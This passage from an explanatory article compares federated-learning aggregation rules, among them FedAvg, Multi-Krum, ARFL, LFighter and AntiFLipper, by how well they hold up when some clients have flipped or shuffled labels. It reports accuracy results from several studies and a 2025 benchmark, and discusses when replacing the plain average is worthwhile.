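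Multi-Krum limited the damage from shuffling on CIFAR-10, losing 7.8 points from its clean-label accuracy, compared with 12.4 for FedAvg. But its clean-label accuracy was 6.6 points below FedAvg's, because it discards some updates every round, even when nothing is wrong with them. On Shakespeare with shuffled labels, Multi-Krum reached only 40.38%, compared with 51.98% for FedAvg.

The clients' CIFAR-10 data were iid, so unusual honest clients cannot explain the poor results there. The results may be poor because some mislabelled updates are closer to the centre than honest ones. If a client whose labels are all the same fits them mainly by raising one bias, as suggested earlier, its update stays short. Suppose two honest updates have length 10 and are nearly perpendicular, as can easily happen with many parameters. They are then about 14 units apart, but a mislabelled update of length 2,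 nearly perpendicular to both, is only about 10 units from each. Multi-Krum would give the mislabelled update a good score. The geometric median would also favour it, because it is equivalent to a weighted average in which updates closer to the result count for more.

This would explain why, on CIFAR-10, flipping hurt the geometric median more than shuffling did, while shuffling hurt FedAvg more. But Li and colleagues did not measure the updates' lengths, and on FEMNIST both rules did better than FedAvg with flipped labels.

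### Giving less weight to clients with high losses

Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning (ARFL), the rule that Li and colleagues designed, uses clients' losses rather than the shape of their updates. Each client measures the global model's loss on its own training data before training, and later sends this loss to the server with its new model. If honest clients have mostly determined the global model, it should fit correct labels better than wrong ones, so corrupted clients should report higher losses.

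The server sorts the clients by loss and gives client $i$ the weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{n_i}{N_p}\left[1 + \frac{N_p\,(\bar{L}_p - L_i)}{\lambda}\right]_+$$

Here $n_i$ is the client's number of examples and $L_i$ is its loss. The $p$ clients with the lowest losses have $N_p$ examples in total and an average loss of $\bar{L}_p$. The plus sign means that negative values become zero, and $p$ is the largest number for which all $p$ clients still have positive weights. Setting $\lambda$ very large gives FedAvg's weights, while setting it near zero puts all the weight on the client with the lowest loss.

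For example, suppose five clients with 100 examples each report losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.5, and $\lambda$ is 500, the total number of examples. The first four clients form the best-fitting group, with an average loss of 0.5. Their weights are 0.27, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.23, and the fifth client's weight is 0. Any client with a loss of 1.75 or more would also get a weight of 0.

When 30% of clients had shuffled labels, ARFL recovered 10.5 of the 12.4 points that FedAvg had lost on CIFAR-10 and almost all of the 20 points it had lost on FEMNIST. This is the best evidence that most of the harm comes from including corrupted clients in the average, and that giving them less weight can undo it. ARFL's results also varied far less than FedAvg's, with a standard deviation over five runs on FEMNIST of 0.31 points instead of 21.33. When half the clients had shuffled labels, ARFL's accuracy was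 only slightly lower, at 69.66% on CIFAR-10 and 81.35% on FEMNIST.

Li and colleagues somewhat favored their own rule in the comparison by choosing $\lambda$ according to whether the data were corrupted. With clean labels they set it 10,000 times higher than with corrupted ones, which makes the rule almost identical to FedAvg. The clean columns of the table therefore don't show how much accuracy the strict, low-$\lambda$ setting would lose if no clients were corrupted but the server's operator didn't know that. The loss may be small for iid data. When Li and colleagues added noise to 30% of clients' CIFAR-10 images and left the labels alone, the strict setting reached 73.48%, against 73.75% for FedAvg.

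The rule also has limits that follow from its reliance on losses:

- It trusts the losses that clients report. A client whose only fault is its labels will report honestly, but Li and colleagues warn that one reporting a falsely low loss would gain weight and could dominate training.
- It struggles when corrupted clients make the same mistake. If enough of them do, the global model begins to fit their labels and their losses fall. Li and colleagues assumed that corrupted clients act independently, and say that the rule cannot handle such high corrupted shares otherwise.
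- It can penalise honest clients with hard data. In the example, a hospital with correct labels but difficult cases and a loss of 1.9 would get no weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that corrupted clients are hard to tell apart from merely different ones.

When they divided CIFAR-10 more unevenly and shuffled 30% of clients, the rule's accuracy fluctuated more and ended lower. They suggest that the honest clients were no longer similar enough for the rule to identify the corrupted ones.

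Li and colleagues did not test source-to-target flipping, which should be harder to detect from a client's average loss. Suppose the fifth client in the example relabels one class in ten and has a loss of 0.5 on its correct labels and 5 on its wrong ones. Its average loss is 0.95, and its weight falls only from 0.20 to about 0.13.

### Looking only at the output layer

Jebreel and colleagues designed a defence, later called LFighter, for this kind of flipping. It uses the earlier finding that honest and mislabelled clients conflict mainly in the output-layer parameters for the two affected classes. The server finds the two classes with the largest output-layer gradients and compares clients only on the parameters for those classes. It then sorts the clients into two groups, discards the group that is smaller or more tightly packed, and averages the rest. A tightly packed group is suspicious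 because clients that make the same labelling mistake tend to send similar updates.

In the iid CIFAR-10 test with dogs relabelled as cats, the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all did worse as the share of corrupted clients grew, while LFighter still did well at 50%. The rules differed much less when few clients were corrupted. With 10% corrupted, the ratio of standard deviation to mean for dog recall was 0.16 under both plain averaging and the median, 0.17 under Multi-Krum and 0.14 under LFighter, against 0.13 for plain averaging with clean labels. At 30%, it was 0.23 under both plain averaging and the median, 0.32 under Multi-Krum and still 0.14 under LFighter. On MNIST with iid data, plain averaging also did well, so the other rules had little to improve.

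### Using clients' reported accuracy

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) also relies on reports from the clients, each of which measures the global model's accuracy on its own labels. The server lowers the trust score of clients whose accuracy is below average, weights the models by trust score, and eventually excludes clients that keep scoring badly. It does not inspect the updates.

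Rahman and colleagues compared this with other rules when 40% of clients swapped the labels of fixed pairs of classes, such as 0 and 1, a form of class-map flipping. All clients took part in every round. The table shows accuracy averaged over all rounds of training, not the accuracy of the finished model.

| Rule | MNIST, iid | MNIST, Dirichlet α = 1 | CIFAR-10, iid | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
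| FedAvg | 51.85% | 53.99% | 47.21% | 50.95% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 96.10% | 95.67% | 63.90% | 60.93% |
| Trimmed mean | 96.18% | 95.61% | 63.77% | 59.66% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.45% | 96.74% | 32.86% | 44.08% |
| LFighter | 97.45% | 96.76% | 69.96% | 64.58% |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06% | 96.77% | 70.09% | 68.23% |

Almost every alternative beat FedAvg here, by more than 40 points on MNIST. The type of corruption probably explains much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. When 40% of clients swap the same classes, the plain average is close to its tipping point of 50%, but a rule that follows the majority can still recover the right answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, the corrupted clients disagreed with one another, so their errors partly cancelled in the plain average.

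Multi-Krum again did worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10. It favours updates with close neighbours, and clients that share a class map may send updates that are close to each other.

AntiFLipper excluded every corrupted client and no honest ones within 18 rounds. But Rahman and colleagues tested it only with 40% of clients corrupted and only on moderately uneven data. They warn that it could exclude an honest client whose data remain unusual, and that it may not immediately flag corrupted clients when there are few of them. Like ARFL, it depends on clients reporting truthfully.

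### The 2025 benchmark

Most of these results come from researchers who were proposing a new defence and had an interest in showing it at its best. Zhang and colleagues instead tested 17 existing defences against 15 attacks, including source-to-target flipping, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both iid and uneven data.

Label flipping lowered average accuracy across the defences from 95.1% to 91.5% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. The model gave the attacker's intended wrong label to 26.6% of the targeted test images on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10. For BadNets, a standard backdoor attack that adds a small pattern to training images and changes their labels, the corresponding rates were 73.3% and 74.2%. Changing labels alone was therefore one of the weaker attacks in the benchmark, but it still did some harm despite the defences.

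The benchmark's scores for individual defences pool label flipping with backdoor attacks, so they do not show which rule handles wrong labels best. A rule that removes backdoors well could get a good score while doing little about mislabelled clients. Zhang and colleagues found that defences generally worked less well with uneven data, and concluded that almost no robust methods exist for that setting. In their tests, most of the rules based on medians or distances took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging to combine the updates.

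### When to replace the average

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) notes that plain averaging remains the default because it scales well and is easy to implement. In its experiments, label flips chosen to harm a plain average also affected the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, so replacing the average does not guarantee safety.

The case for replacing the plain average is strongest when clients hold similar data and perhaps 30% or more of them may be corrupted, especially if the corrupted clients are likely to share the same error. A group of hospitals that see similar patients and buy software from the same few suppliers might fit. The choice of rule still matters a great deal, since Multi-Krum did worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 in both the Li and the Rahman experiments. Rules that use losses, accuracies or output layers have done better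 against wrong labels, but mostly in tests by their designers.

Replacing the plain average often gains little when one client in ten is corrupted, the clients have similar data and the model is flexible. Under those conditions, the plain average lost at most 0.3 points on MNIST in Peng and colleagues' experiments, less than some robust rules lose when every label is correct. There may be more reason to switch with a simple linear model, or when recall for a single class matters more than overall accuracy.

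Peng and colleagues recommend keeping the plain average when clients' data differ strongly, or when wrong labels change a client's gradient no more than ordinary differences between honest clients do. In their tests, the average gradually came to outperform the robust rules as the data became more uneven or the corrupted client had fewer wrong labels. This is a reason not to use a robust rule when one hospital in a federation treats a rare condition, even if another has bad labels. If the main worry is that a few clients with huge datasets will dominate, the cap on dataset size discussed earlier limits their influence without requiring the server to decide whose data look wrong.
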